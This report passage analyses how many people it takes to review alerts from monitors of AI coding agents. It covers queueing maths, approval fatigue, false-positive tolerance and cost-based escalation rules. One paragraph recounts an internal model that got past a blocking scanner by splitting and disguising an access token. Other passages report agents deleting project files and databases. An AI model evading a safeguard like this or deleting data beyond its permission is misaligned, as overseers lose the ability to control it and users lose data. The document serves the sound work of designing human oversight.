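Here *λ* is the number of alerts arriving per hour, *c* is the number of reviewers, *μ* is the number of alerts each reviewer can close per hour, and *P* is the probability that all reviewers are busy when a new alert arrives. As the arrival rate approaches the reviewers' combined capacity, the denominator approaches zero and the wait becomes very long.

Alerts wait much longer as reviewers near capacity. If one reviewer can close six alerts an hour and three arrive each hour, a new alert waits ten minutes on average. The average wait rises to 40 minutes at 4.8 alerts an hour, or 80% of capacity, and to more than three hours at 95%. Larger teams cope better because someone is more likely to be free. With ten reviewers sharing one queue at 95% of capacity, the average wait would be about 17 minutes.

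The formula assumes that alerts arrive independently and that review times vary only moderately. Both assumptions are optimistic for agent monitors. Suppose 95% of alerts take five minutes to review and the rest take 105 minutes. The average is still ten minutes, but the average wait for a single reviewer working at 80% of capacity rises from 40 minutes to nearly two hours, because each long review delays every alert queued behind it.

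False alarms tend to arrive together. A monitor that wrongly flags use of a new internal tool may flag hundreds of sessions on the day the company introduces it. A team of 40 could close 1,440 alerts a day, 140 more than usually arrive. If the new tool caused 700 extra false alarms, the team would need five days to catch up.

Some mistakes also create more work later. If a false alarm stops a developer's task, the developer will probably run it again, and the new session may set off the same alert. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a related problem, in which errors that reviewers miss in AI-produced work return as rework. The rework can worsen congestion even if the number of new tasks stays the same.

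How much a delay matters depends on whether anyone can still undo the action. *SARC* treats an escalation to a person as ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time in which the action can be undone. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds, so a queue for human review could have prevented it only if the system held the command until someone reviewed it.

Anthropic had a review backlog in spring 2026, although the flags were on the environments in which it trains its models, not on agents' sessions. The company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to judge each flagged environment, and problems arrived faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, partly because of the backlog and partly because software faults had caused some models to train accidentally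 on their own written reasoning. During the freeze it rebuilt the review process and flagged more than 10% of the environments. Few companies could stop using coding agents for that long to clear their alerts.

### What a reviewer has to do

Ten minutes is too little time to read a long session in full. In the longest third of the sessions that Sun and colleagues studied, the median length was about 86,000 tokens, or roughly 65,000 words. Reading that at 250 words a minute would take more than four hours. A reviewer with ten minutes can read about 4% of it, and so depends on the monitor to flag the relevant part.

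Reviewers may need to see more than the flagged action to judge an alert. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt because the command contained an access token. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them when the command ran. A reviewer who saw only the final command could easily miss the connection to the earlier block. In this case, the model had explained its actions in its reasoning and its comments to the user, so a reviewer with access to them would need much less time.

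The reviewer has to work out what the user wanted. If the transcript doesn't make this clear, the reviewer has to ask the user, and the alert stays open until the user answers. The reviewer also has to decide whether the action was allowed and check whether anything needs repair. An unauthorised deletion may have done no harm, and an agent that had permission to delete a folder may have deleted the wrong one.

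Recording the decision and the reason takes more time, but without these records the company cannot calculate its monitor's precision or recognise a repeated false alarm. Some alerts also lead the company to add an exception to the monitor's rules. Someone has to write the exception and check that it would not let harmful actions through, which could easily take longer than the original review.

### What OpenAI asks of developers

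OpenAI leaves most of the alert review to the companies that build software on its models. OpenAI's misalignment monitoring checks whether an agent interprets the user's instructions correctly when handling sensitive data or making destructive changes. A person then has to judge whether each alert is correct.

Coverage depends on how the customer's software connects to the model. OpenAI can stop a conversation automatically only if the software uses one of several features that let OpenAI link later requests to the same conversation. Other requests to its main programming interface, the Responses API, can produce alerts but not automatic stops. The monitoring does not cover the Chat Completions interface.

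OpenAI tells developers that when their application receives the error code for a blocked request, it should stop sending actions for that conversation and not retry the blocked work automatically. Developers should also keep the relevant records and show the error to the person responsible for the task, who compares the agent's actions with the intended work and reviews any changes already made.

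Developers can also have alerts sent to their own systems, but the first message contains only an identification number. The developer's software has to use that number to fetch the alert, then use two other numbers in the alert to find the session in the company's own records. The alert may give no reason, and any reason it gives describes the category, not what happened. A field confirming that OpenAI has registered a block does not prove that the agent has stopped, so someone also has to check the state of the task. Without good records, a company may be unable to tell whether the alert was false.

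A false alarm may take much longer to deal with than to recognise, because the developer generally cannot resume a stopped conversation. If the alarm stopped an agent halfway through moving a database, someone has to work out which steps the agent completed before a new session can safely continue the work.

ChatGPT and Codex users can sometimes let a paused session continue. OpenAI advises them to leave the task stopped if they cannot tell whether continuing is appropriate. Users on mobile, or those covered by an arrangement for OpenAI to retain no data, may get no detailed explanation and have no way to resume.

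When OpenAI restored access to the long-running model that had split the token, its staff could also continue after a false alarm. OpenAI made the first version of the monitor for that model deliberately conservative and later tuned it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. OpenAI does not report how many of these interruptions there were or how much time they took.

### What it costs to have AI read the transcripts

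If people cannot read every flagged session in full, a company can have other models read the sessions first. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows that this can be expensive when sessions are long and questions are difficult.

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had the roughly 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. A person would need about 100 hours to read one two-million-token transcript. The researchers instead gave the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large groups of other agents. OpenAI had to raise the researchers' usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

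The analysis cost roughly $400,000, which OpenAI covered with free API credits. That is about $300 per transcript, although the total also includes the analysis of the messages. At that rate, reviewing the worked example's 1,300 daily alerts in the same depth would cost about $400,000 a day. Routine alerts should be much cheaper to review, because most sessions are shorter and the reviewer only has to judge one suspected problem, not reconstruct how hundreds of agents worked together.

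Despite the expense, people still had to review the analysis agents' work. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and did not always highlight the most important findings. The researchers tried to spot-check the work, but short extracts made little sense without a lot of surrounding context. It took them some time to notice that one agent had left a large amount of data out of a figure. Another agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

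METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that people could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI. A company faces the same trade-off with its alerts. It can have models close most of them and accept some errors that nobody catches, or have people check the models' work and save less time.

Anthropic ran an even larger search after its models reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. People would have needed about 1.5 million hours to review them at ten minutes each. An earlier, faster search had saved labour but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident.

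People also do only a small part of the work in Anthropic's routine monitoring. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) combines two of the company's disclosures to estimate that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. At ten minutes per transcript, reviewing them all would take about 560 full-time reviewers, whereas the 50 or so that people read each week take about eight hours. The workload is manageable only because automated filtering settles the other 99.95%. If the filter wrongly dismisses a flag, a person will probably never see it.

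### The missing measurements

No published study appears to have timed how long people spend on false alarms from monitors of coding agents, so the staffing figures above assume ten minutes per alarm. The company in the first row would need 18 reviewers if the average were five minutes and 108 if it were 30 minutes.

Turan compares two guards that draw on the same limited human attention, one escalating five actions a day and the other 500. But the results come from a model of a reviewer, not from timing real people.

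The closest evidence on human reviewers comes from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests and found that reviews took several times as long to complete as reviewers gained experience. Over the same period, reviewers wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines of code. The paper's explanation is that requests waited longer and reviewers inspected them less actively. A team that measures only the time from alert to decision could therefore mistake waiting time for review work.

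Companies could collect better figures without a special study. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking the age of the approval queue, the number of approvals per hour and the time reviewers spend on each item. If a company also recorded which alerts turned out to be false, it could add up the hours reviewers spent on them. It would have to count separately the time developers lost when false alarms stopped their work, because the reviewers' records would not include it.

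### A comparison with security operations centres

A security operations centre is a team that watches a company's computer systems for attacks. These teams have sorted automated alerts for decades. Junior staff usually review the alerts first and pass serious cases to more experienced investigators. In large centres, detection rules produce hundreds to thousands of alerts per shift, according to practitioner reports cited by Ndichu and colleagues. At ten minutes each, 1,000 alerts would take 28 analysts about six hours, which is close to the workload in the worked example.

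Analysts never judge some alerts. Ndichu and colleagues call the share left unjudged the "uninvestigated rate" and cite industry reports of growing backlogs. In the organisation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks, reviewing every alert for ten minutes would take nearly 1,700 hours for each one linked to a true attack. Analysts therefore filter and group alerts before investigating, and some suppress whole categories.

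Security alerts are a useful comparison because they are also numerous and rarely turn out to be real attacks, but the time per alert may be different for coding agents. Security alerts come from many overlapping tools, and one attack can set off several of them, so an analyst may close a whole group at once. An agent's transcript can be far longer than a typical security alert, but it contains the user's request and sometimes the agent's reasoning, which can make intent much easier to judge than it is from network traffic. Unlike an analyst dealing with an attacker, a company can also return many agent alerts to the agent as denials, as auto mode does, so that the agent can try a safer method.

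### A comparison with open-source maintainers

Volunteers who maintain open-source software had a similar problem in 2026, when AI-written reports of supposed security flaws began arriving in large numbers. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimates that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week. Some projects now get hundreds at once. He suggests a report may take a maintainer two to eight hours, so three reports would take 6 to 24 hours and 200 would take 400 to 1,600.

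Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports submitted to the project in 2025 were legitimate. If each report took Robinson's figure of two to eight hours, curl's maintainers would have spent at least 40 to 160 hours per genuine flaw. Stenberg closed the programme that paid for reports, then reopened submissions a month later without the payments. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* makes the general point that contributions have become easier to produce but not easier to review.

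Some maintainers receive too many reports to spend hours on each. In Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), a maintainer describes receiving 20 to 40 reports a week, almost all written by AI. At two hours each, even 20 reports would fill a working week. The maintainer triages them with an AI agent, repeatedly challenging its conclusions, and often has to explain to another AI why the reported behaviour is not a security flaw in the software.

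Delays in a later stage of security review also grew during 2026. After a project publishes a security advisory on GitHub, a reviewed version may appear in GitHub's database. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) found that the median time from publication to the reviewed version rose from 0.4 days for advisories published in January to 5.7 days for those published in May and 41.4 days for those published in September. Advisories arriving faster than reviewers could process them would cause such an increase, but the delays alone do not establish that this was the cause.

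Bug reports probably take longer to check than most agent alerts. A maintainer has to find out whether a flaw exists, often by trying to reproduce it, while an alert points to an action already in the transcript. People who submit reports may also want payment or credit, and some argue when a maintainer rejects their claim. Most importantly, a company can change its own monitor's threshold or rules, but an open-source maintainer cannot control the agents that strangers use to produce reports.

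## What repeated false alarms do to attention and trust

The staffing figures are based on reviewers judging the last alert of the day as carefully as the first. After many false alarms, reviewers may examine each alert less closely or begin to doubt the monitor. They may also stop alerts by switching the monitor off or approving whole classes of action in advance. These effects can occur separately. For example, a reviewer can click through alerts out of habit while still trusting the monitor, or read every alert but wrongly dismiss correct ones out of distrust.

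All three effects let more harmful actions through, even if the monitor's recall stays the same. If a monitor flags 80% of harmful actions and reviewers recognise only half of the flagged ones as harmful, the company stops 40% of them overall.

Most of the evidence on coding agents concerns permission prompts rather than monitor alerts. A prompt usually appears because the agent is about to take a certain type of action, such as running a shell command, not because a monitor found that action suspicious. Users may experience a long series of harmless prompts much like a series of false alarms, but they have less reason to take any single prompt seriously than they would an alert.

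### What a high approval rate means

"Approval fatigue" is the usual name for paying less attention to requests as they accumulate. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. The company does not explain how it calculated either figure, so the difference may not be a trend.

Neither figure proves that users are inattentive, because the approval rate is weak evidence about attention when most actions are harmless. If 1% of prompts ask for something unacceptable, a user who judged every prompt perfectly would approve 99%, which is more than real users approve, and a user who approved without reading would reach 100%. A better measure of attention is the share of dangerous prompts that users approve, which nobody can calculate from the overall rate.

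Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but still takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex. For comparison, it reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The gap between 3% and 39% is weak evidence about attention, because a plan gives users more to disagree with than a single command does. They may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach.

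### How people and a classifier handled the same dangerous commands

Anthropic published an experiment in August that provides stronger evidence. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest.

Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command to see whether the tester would approve it. The command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier. The table shows the results, with the missing cells calculated from the published counts.

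| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode stopped 89.0%. Testers refused only six of the 116 that auto mode allowed, so using both would have raised the share stopped to 89.6%.

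Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length. We would expect the drop in refusals if people tire of prompts, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

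Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session, so fatigue from the session also cannot explain most of the misses. Some testers may already have been in the habit of approving prompts at work. Others may have seen little reason to protect a test environment that held none of their own files. People would probably be more careful with their own production database, though the experiment cannot show how much more.

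Anthropic was evaluating its own product and reports no false-positive rate for either the testers or the classifier in this experiment. A classifier that blocked every command would have stopped all the dangerous ones. Auto mode's earlier false-positive rate of 0.4% makes such blocking unlikely, but that figure comes from an older version and different commands.

The experiment also compared auto mode with how these testers handled prompts, not with careful review. In March, Anthropic conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

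Evidence from real work suggests the same thing but is harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, rating how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work. The safety systems may also have flagged different kinds of session in each mode.

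### What developers report about their own attention

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

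About 77% of respondents also said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. A developer who barely glances at a request to list a folder but reads every deletion command saves time without giving up much safety.

But Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw. People may overestimate how carefully they read, and the survey's volunteers may have been more interested in permissions than the paid testers were. So people's claims that they read carefully are poor evidence that a review process works.

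Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, such as reading secrets and running destructive commands. It found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

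Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who give agents more freedom may see more go wrong, so the difference doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless.

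Some developers who approve more actions in advance may have shifted their attention from individual actions to the overall direction of the work. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. A developer who works this way could catch an agent that misunderstood the task, but would not have time to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

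Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may approve out of fatigue or under time pressure. A company that tunes its monitor on reviewers' decisions faces the same problem. If reviewers close alerts without reading them, those decisions will train the monitor to treat the flagged actions as harmless.

### Whether more selective prompts restore attention

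If harmless prompts make people careless, people should judge better when fewer of the prompts are harmless. An experiment in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, allows this comparison, although the participants were not software developers and the agent did everyday tasks. The participants supervised a simulated day in which the agent took 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven, such as reading the user's private messages, went beyond them.

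One group of 34 people had to approve or deny all 18 actions. For another group of 44, a model approved eight of the necessary actions and left the other ten for people to decide, including all seven that overstepped. People should therefore have denied 39% of the prompts in the first group and 70% in the second.

The more selective prompts did not lead to better decisions. People approved 40.3% of the overstepping actions when they saw every action and 46.1% when they saw only the actions the model selected. The groups were small enough that this difference could be due to chance, but it looks unlikely that the selection improved decisions much.

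Several features of the experiment could have hidden a benefit. Participants spent only about two minutes on their decisions, so they had little time to become tired. Some of the overstepping actions were mild, and participants may have wanted them. For example, more than 80% of each group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, although the task did not include this. Both groups also saw the same neutral descriptions of the actions, with no reason for suspicion. A monitor's alert may include such a reason, which could help the reviewer.

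Older research on computer security warnings gives another reason to doubt that precision alone will keep people attentive. Salerno and colleagues cite studies showing that repeated exposure to warnings can reduce attention, including a 2018 study by Vance and colleagues that used brain imaging, eye tracking and field experiments. If repetition itself dulls attention, a reviewer could also tire of a long series of correct alerts. But the same research found that presentation affects how people respond to warnings, so a company can change how it presents alerts as well as how many it sends.

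Developers may also pay more attention when they have something concrete to inspect. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who read diffs (line-by-line views of code changes) less often approved four types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. This could simply be because careful developers both read diffs and review actions closely.

### How false alarms reduce trust in static analysis

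The best-documented case of people losing trust in a tool is static analysis. As with agent alerts, many of its warnings are wrong, and a developer has to check each one. But the developer usually has more time, because a suspected defect in code can wait, whereas an agent's command may already have run.

In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010), Bessey, Block and colleagues described what they had learned from selling the bug-finding tool Coverity. In their experience, when more than about 30% of the tool's reports were false positives, this easily caused problems because people began to ignore the tool. That limit, which corresponds to a precision of about 70%, was a judgement based on work with customers, not the result of a controlled experiment.

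Bessey and colleagues also described a cycle in which people who distrusted the tool labelled complicated but genuine bugs as false positives, which reduced their trust further. If reviewers of agent alerts did this, the company might respond to the apparent false alarms by raising the threshold, and so miss more misbehaviour, when it needed to explain the alerts better.

Google's published limit for the static-analysis checks it shows during code review is stricter, at 10%, but it defines false positives differently. It counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it, so a correct warning that the developer misunderstands or ignores counts as false. This measures whether a check is useful to developers, but it would be risky to use for an agent monitor, because correct alerts that tired reviewers ignored would count against the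 monitor.

Current monitors would usually exceed Coverity's limit of 30% false alarms. In the worked example with a 2% base rate, 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, about 75% of alerts were wrong. To bring that share down to 30%, the monitor would need a false-positive rate of about 0.7%, or about 0.03% if the base rate were 0.1%.

Thirty per cent is not a universal limit, though. In *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?* (Eyes Above The Waves, 2017), a developer of such tools describes people on various projects working through large numbers of false positives in case any were real. They considered an inaccurate tool worthwhile if it caught bugs that people missed. Reviewers of agent alerts might accept low precision for the same reason, if the few real problems they find are serious and each alert is quick to check.

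Still, Microsoft developers surveyed by Christakis and Bird were willing to miss some bugs if the false-positive rate fell substantially, according to *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026). A company may prefer a different balance for its agents, because the developer spends time on every false alarm, while the company and its customers may bear most of the damage from a deletion that the monitor misses.

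False alarms are only one reason people lose trust. The literature review *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2026) found them among developers' recurring complaints in over two-thirds of the papers it covered. It defines a false positive as a warning about code that has no real vulnerability, and links the hours wasted on such warnings to lower trust. But a count of papers does not measure how much each false alarm reduces trust. *Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?* (2026), which concerns programs that run on blockchains, attributes distrust to missed flaws, unclear explanations and poor integration with other tools, as well as false alarms. A monitor that raised fewer alarms because it missed more misbehaviour could therefore still lose trust.

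Wang and colleagues argue that when a safeguard blocks an agent's legitimate action without an explanation, the user cannot tell what went wrong and trusts the safeguard less, but they do not measure this effect. If they are right, each false alarm in auto mode may damage trust more because the message "Blocked by classifier" gives no reason.

### Switching off the checks

People who are tired of warnings can suppress them. In static analysis, developers often add a note to the code that tells the tool to ignore a warning. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) cites research that traces many of these notes to false positives, as well as to vague messages, poor configuration and third-party code.

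Users of coding agents can do the same with permission rules. According to Anthropic, the share of active command-line users with a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt was growing by about one percentage point a week in June 2026. About 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

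These figures do not show how many people acted out of fatigue. Someone whose agent works in an isolated environment with no valuable data may reasonably turn off the prompts. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But Anthropic reports that its customer Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

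Approving commands in advance can do more lasting damage than approving a single prompt without reading it. A developer who skips one prompt may still read the next, but one who permanently allows all Python commands will no longer be prompted about them. Wang and colleagues observe that each click on "always allow" widens an agent's permissions, and that the products they studied have no systematic way to narrow them again.

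Some users have lost data after turning off protections. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of the code editor Cursor who disabled delete protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The researchers collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, in which coding agents damaged or leaked files or had weaknesses that could let them do so. Most came from GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output.

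Problems with user review were among the causes in 105 of the 290 reports (36%). In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, typically because the user had turned on a mode that skips approval prompts. In 31, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information, and at least six reports involved both problems. Faults in the model were among the causes in 168 reports, and faults in the software that runs the agent's commands were among the causes in 218.

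Zhong and colleagues attribute the automatic approvals to fatigue and say that users would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. The counts show that approval was automatic, but not why each user chose it. Public reports also leave out sessions where automatic approval caused no harm, so they cannot show how much it raises the risk.

For the 31 reports with uninformative prompts, closer attention might not have helped. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. Another user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a dense shell script that also checked whether the file existed and searched it afterwards, and it included an option to skip future prompts for that kind of edit. Even a user who read every word would have had to understand the script to know what it would change.

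## Setting sensitivity when reviewers are few

Every extra alert takes some of the reviewers' time and may make them less careful with the next one, so a company has to choose which cases to send them. The best choice depends on how long a review takes, how much harm a missed problem does, and how often reviewers recognise a real problem when they see one.

### When a review is worth its cost

Call the cost of reviewing one case *c*, the loss from missing a real problem *L*, and the probability that a reviewer recognises a real problem *q*. Suppose a case has probability *p* of being harmful. If nobody reviews it, the expected loss is *pL*. If someone does, the company pays *c* and still loses *L* when the case is harmful and the reviewer misses it, so the expected cost is *c* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. Review is the cheaper option when:

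*p* > *c* / (*qL*)

*L* should include only the loss that a review could still prevent. For a command awaiting approval, that may be all of the damage. For a finished session, it is the damage that someone can still repair or stop from spreading.

Suppose a miss costs 50 times as much as a review (*L* = 50*c*). With a perfect reviewer (*q* = 1), the cut-off is 2%, so the least suspicious cases worth reviewing include 49 false alarms for every real problem. If reviewers recognise half the real problems (*q* = 0.5), the cut-off rises to 4%. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and at that rate the cut-off would be about 15%.

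A monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has a precision of 25% when 2% of sessions are harmful, so its alerts are worth reviewing in all three cases. When 0.1% of sessions are harmful, its precision falls to 1.6%, which is too low to justify review even by a perfect reviewer. If a miss were weighted 100 times as heavily as a review, the minimum precision that justifies review by a perfect reviewer would fall to 1%, and the same alerts would be worth reviewing.

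*Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves a version of this rule, assuming that the person who takes over never makes mistakes. An agent should hand over a decision when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of the person's labour divided by the cost of an error. The proof also assumes that the agent estimates this chance accurately, and the paper shows that costs rise as the estimates become more biased in either direction.

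Monitors have the same problem, because a score of 7 out of 10 does not mean a 70% probability of harm. To use the rule, a company has to label a sample of cases at each score to find what share are harmful. METR's monitors almost always gave scores of 0 or 10, so they would distinguish little more than two levels of risk.

The company also has to measure *q*. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends adding known bad cases to the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. The company can also use past cases if someone with enough time first works out the right answers, then compares them with the decisions reviewers make under their normal workload.

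### What a fixed budget changes

The rule assumes that a company can pay for every worthwhile review, but the number of reviewers is usually fixed in the short term. Suppose a monitor sorts a day's 20,000 sessions into four groups:

| Monitor's rating | Sessions | Harmful sessions | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Medium | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Low | 4,000 | 120 | 3% |
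| Minimal | 14,800 | 80 | 0.5% |

With the 2% cut-off, reviewers should read the first three groups, which contain 5,200 sessions. Thirty reviewers who each close 36 alerts a day can read only 1,080. They find the most harmful sessions by reading all 200 sessions rated high and 880 of those rated medium. The effective cut-off is then 10%, and the reviewers see about 188 harmful sessions instead of the 320 in all three groups.

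Under a budget, the rule is *p* > (*c* + *s*) / (*qL*), where *s* is the net benefit to the company of one more review. Here an extra review would prevent an expected loss of 10% × 50*c* = 5*c*, so *s* is 5*c* − *c* = 4*c*. A company can use *s* to judge whether to hire more reviewers.

If every miss causes the same loss, *L* no longer affects which sessions get reviewed once the budget runs out, because reviewers start with the most suspicious ones. If losses differ, the company should rank sessions by expected loss, *pL*. A 1% chance of a loss of 5,000*c*, such as a deleted production database, should come before a 20% chance of a loss of 50*c*. If some reviews take much longer than others, the company should also divide *pL* by the review time.

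Many teams fix a false-positive rate instead, as METR did when it chose 5%. This limits the share of harmless sessions that the monitor flags, but not the number. If the company's agents ran twice as many sessions, a 5% rate would produce twice as many false alarms for the same reviewers to check.

Fixing the false-positive rate implicitly sets how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In a test on bank fraud, *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) found that aiming for the highest recall at a 5% false-positive rate was equivalent to treating a missed fraud as about 17.5 times as costly as a false alarm. If fraud were ten times rarer and the detector equally good, the same 5% rate would imply a ratio of about 175.

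Reviewing only the *k* most suspicious cases each day keeps the workload constant, but the cut-off then moves with the day's cases. On a quiet day, reviewers may spend time on cases that are not worth reviewing. A company can avoid this by reviewing only those top *k* cases whose chance of being harmful also exceeds *c*/(*qL*). If the monitor in the example rated 1,500 sessions high one day, a limit of 1,080 would leave 420 of them unread, although each had a 50% chance of being harmful. The company therefore also needs a way to bring in extra reviewers when the number of likely problems exceeds the limit.

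### When more review lets through more danger

So far *q* has stayed the same however many alerts a reviewer gets. Turan models what happens if it falls. The model uses the set of 125 coding-agent actions in which the monitor had to flag nearly every safe action to catch all the dangerous ones. Turan first assigned a cost to each decision:

| Correct label | Cost of allowing without review | Cost of sending to a person |
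|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

With these costs and Claude Haiku scoring the actions, the cheapest policy sent almost everything to a person. The test set makes this result hard to avoid, because only 42 actions were safe, while 52 needed approval and 31 should have been blocked. Allowing them all would cost 14.5 per action on average, and sending them all to a person would cost about 0.6. Even a company whose monitor gave every action the same score would do better to review everything. Turan acknowledges that the 50-to-1 ratio drives the result.

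That calculation assumes a perfect reviewer. Turan then let the reviewer's reliability fall as the number of reviews, *ℓ*, increased:

*q*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

*C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, but the catch rate falls to half by the 50th review and is one in five from the 65th onwards. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that got through because either the monitor or the tired reviewer allowed them.

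| Reviewer capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, reviewing every action lets through more danger than reviewing 64% to 72% of them. Each review of a safe action tires the reviewer and makes them more likely to approve a dangerous one later.

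The result depends on the order of the reviews. If the reviewer took the riskiest actions first, extra reviews would come last and could not weaken the earlier ones, so reviewing everything would let through the least danger. A reviewer who reads stored transcripts can work in that order, but one who approves commands while agents wait usually has to take them as they arrive, so the result is more relevant to live approval.

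The table rests on an assumption about fatigue, because Turan did not study people. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, whereas Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

The percentages are also specific to the test set, where about two-thirds of the actions needed approval or blocking, a far larger share than in real traffic. A company that reviewed 64% of 20,000 sessions a day would have 12,800 to read, nearly all of them harmless. In real traffic too, extra alerts may make live review less safe beyond some point.

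### Assigning cases to people who tire or run out of time

Turan credits the main ideas to two earlier systems, DeCCaF and FALCON. Both come from research on learning to defer, in which software learns when to decide a case itself and when to pass it to a person.

DeCCaF, built by Alves and colleagues, assigns fraud alerts to analysts who can each review only a limited number. It uses past decisions to estimate how likely each analyst is to judge a particular alert correctly, then assigns a whole batch at once so that no one exceeds their limit. Choosing the best analyst for each alert separately could send every alert to one person. DeCCaF needs only one analyst's decision per past alert, which is all that many companies have.

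Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF with teams of nine simulated analysts on synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of which were fraudulent. It reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average and beat an existing deferral method in five of six scenarios. The sixth comparison, where a missed fraud cost about 88 times as much as a false alarm, was inconclusive, and DeCCaF did no better there than assigning alerts at random. It did beat the existing method in another scenario with the same cost ratio and more alerts. A ratio that high is plausible for dangerous agent actions.

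DeCCaF assumes that an analyst is as accurate at the end of the day as at the start, whereas *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that accounts for fatigue. Its simulated person becomes more accurate during a short warm-up, then less accurate with each further case. Cases that the AI handles do not tire the person. Software trained by trial and error decides which cases to refer, taking into account how each referral will affect later ones and keeping the person's workload between an upper and a lower limit.

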